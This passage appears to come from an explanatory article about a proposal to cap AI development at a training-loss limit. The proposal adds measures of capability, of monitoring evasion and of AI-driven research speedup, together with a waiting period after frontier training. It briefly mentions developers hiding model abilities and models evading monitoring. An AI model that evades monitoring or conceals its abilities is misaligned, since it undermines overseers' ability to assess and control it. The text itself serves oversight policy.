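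They still think the limit would be worth having. Even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, and a company may never use all its stored progress if the limit lasts or if regulators relax it gradually. They think auditors could probably catch crude attempts to distort the measure by reading the training code and data, and by training a suspect model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. A third party could also measure every company's models on the same text, which would make their losses easier to compare.

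Along with loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a frontier model before using it to develop stronger ones.

Companies would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. The cautious rule is to stop when any one of them reaches its limit. With an additional limit of 145 on the capability index, for example, the rule would have stopped o3 as well as GPT-4.5. But it would also stop harmless models more often. If each of the four measures had a 5% chance of stopping a harmless model, the chance that at least one of them would do so could be as high as 20%.
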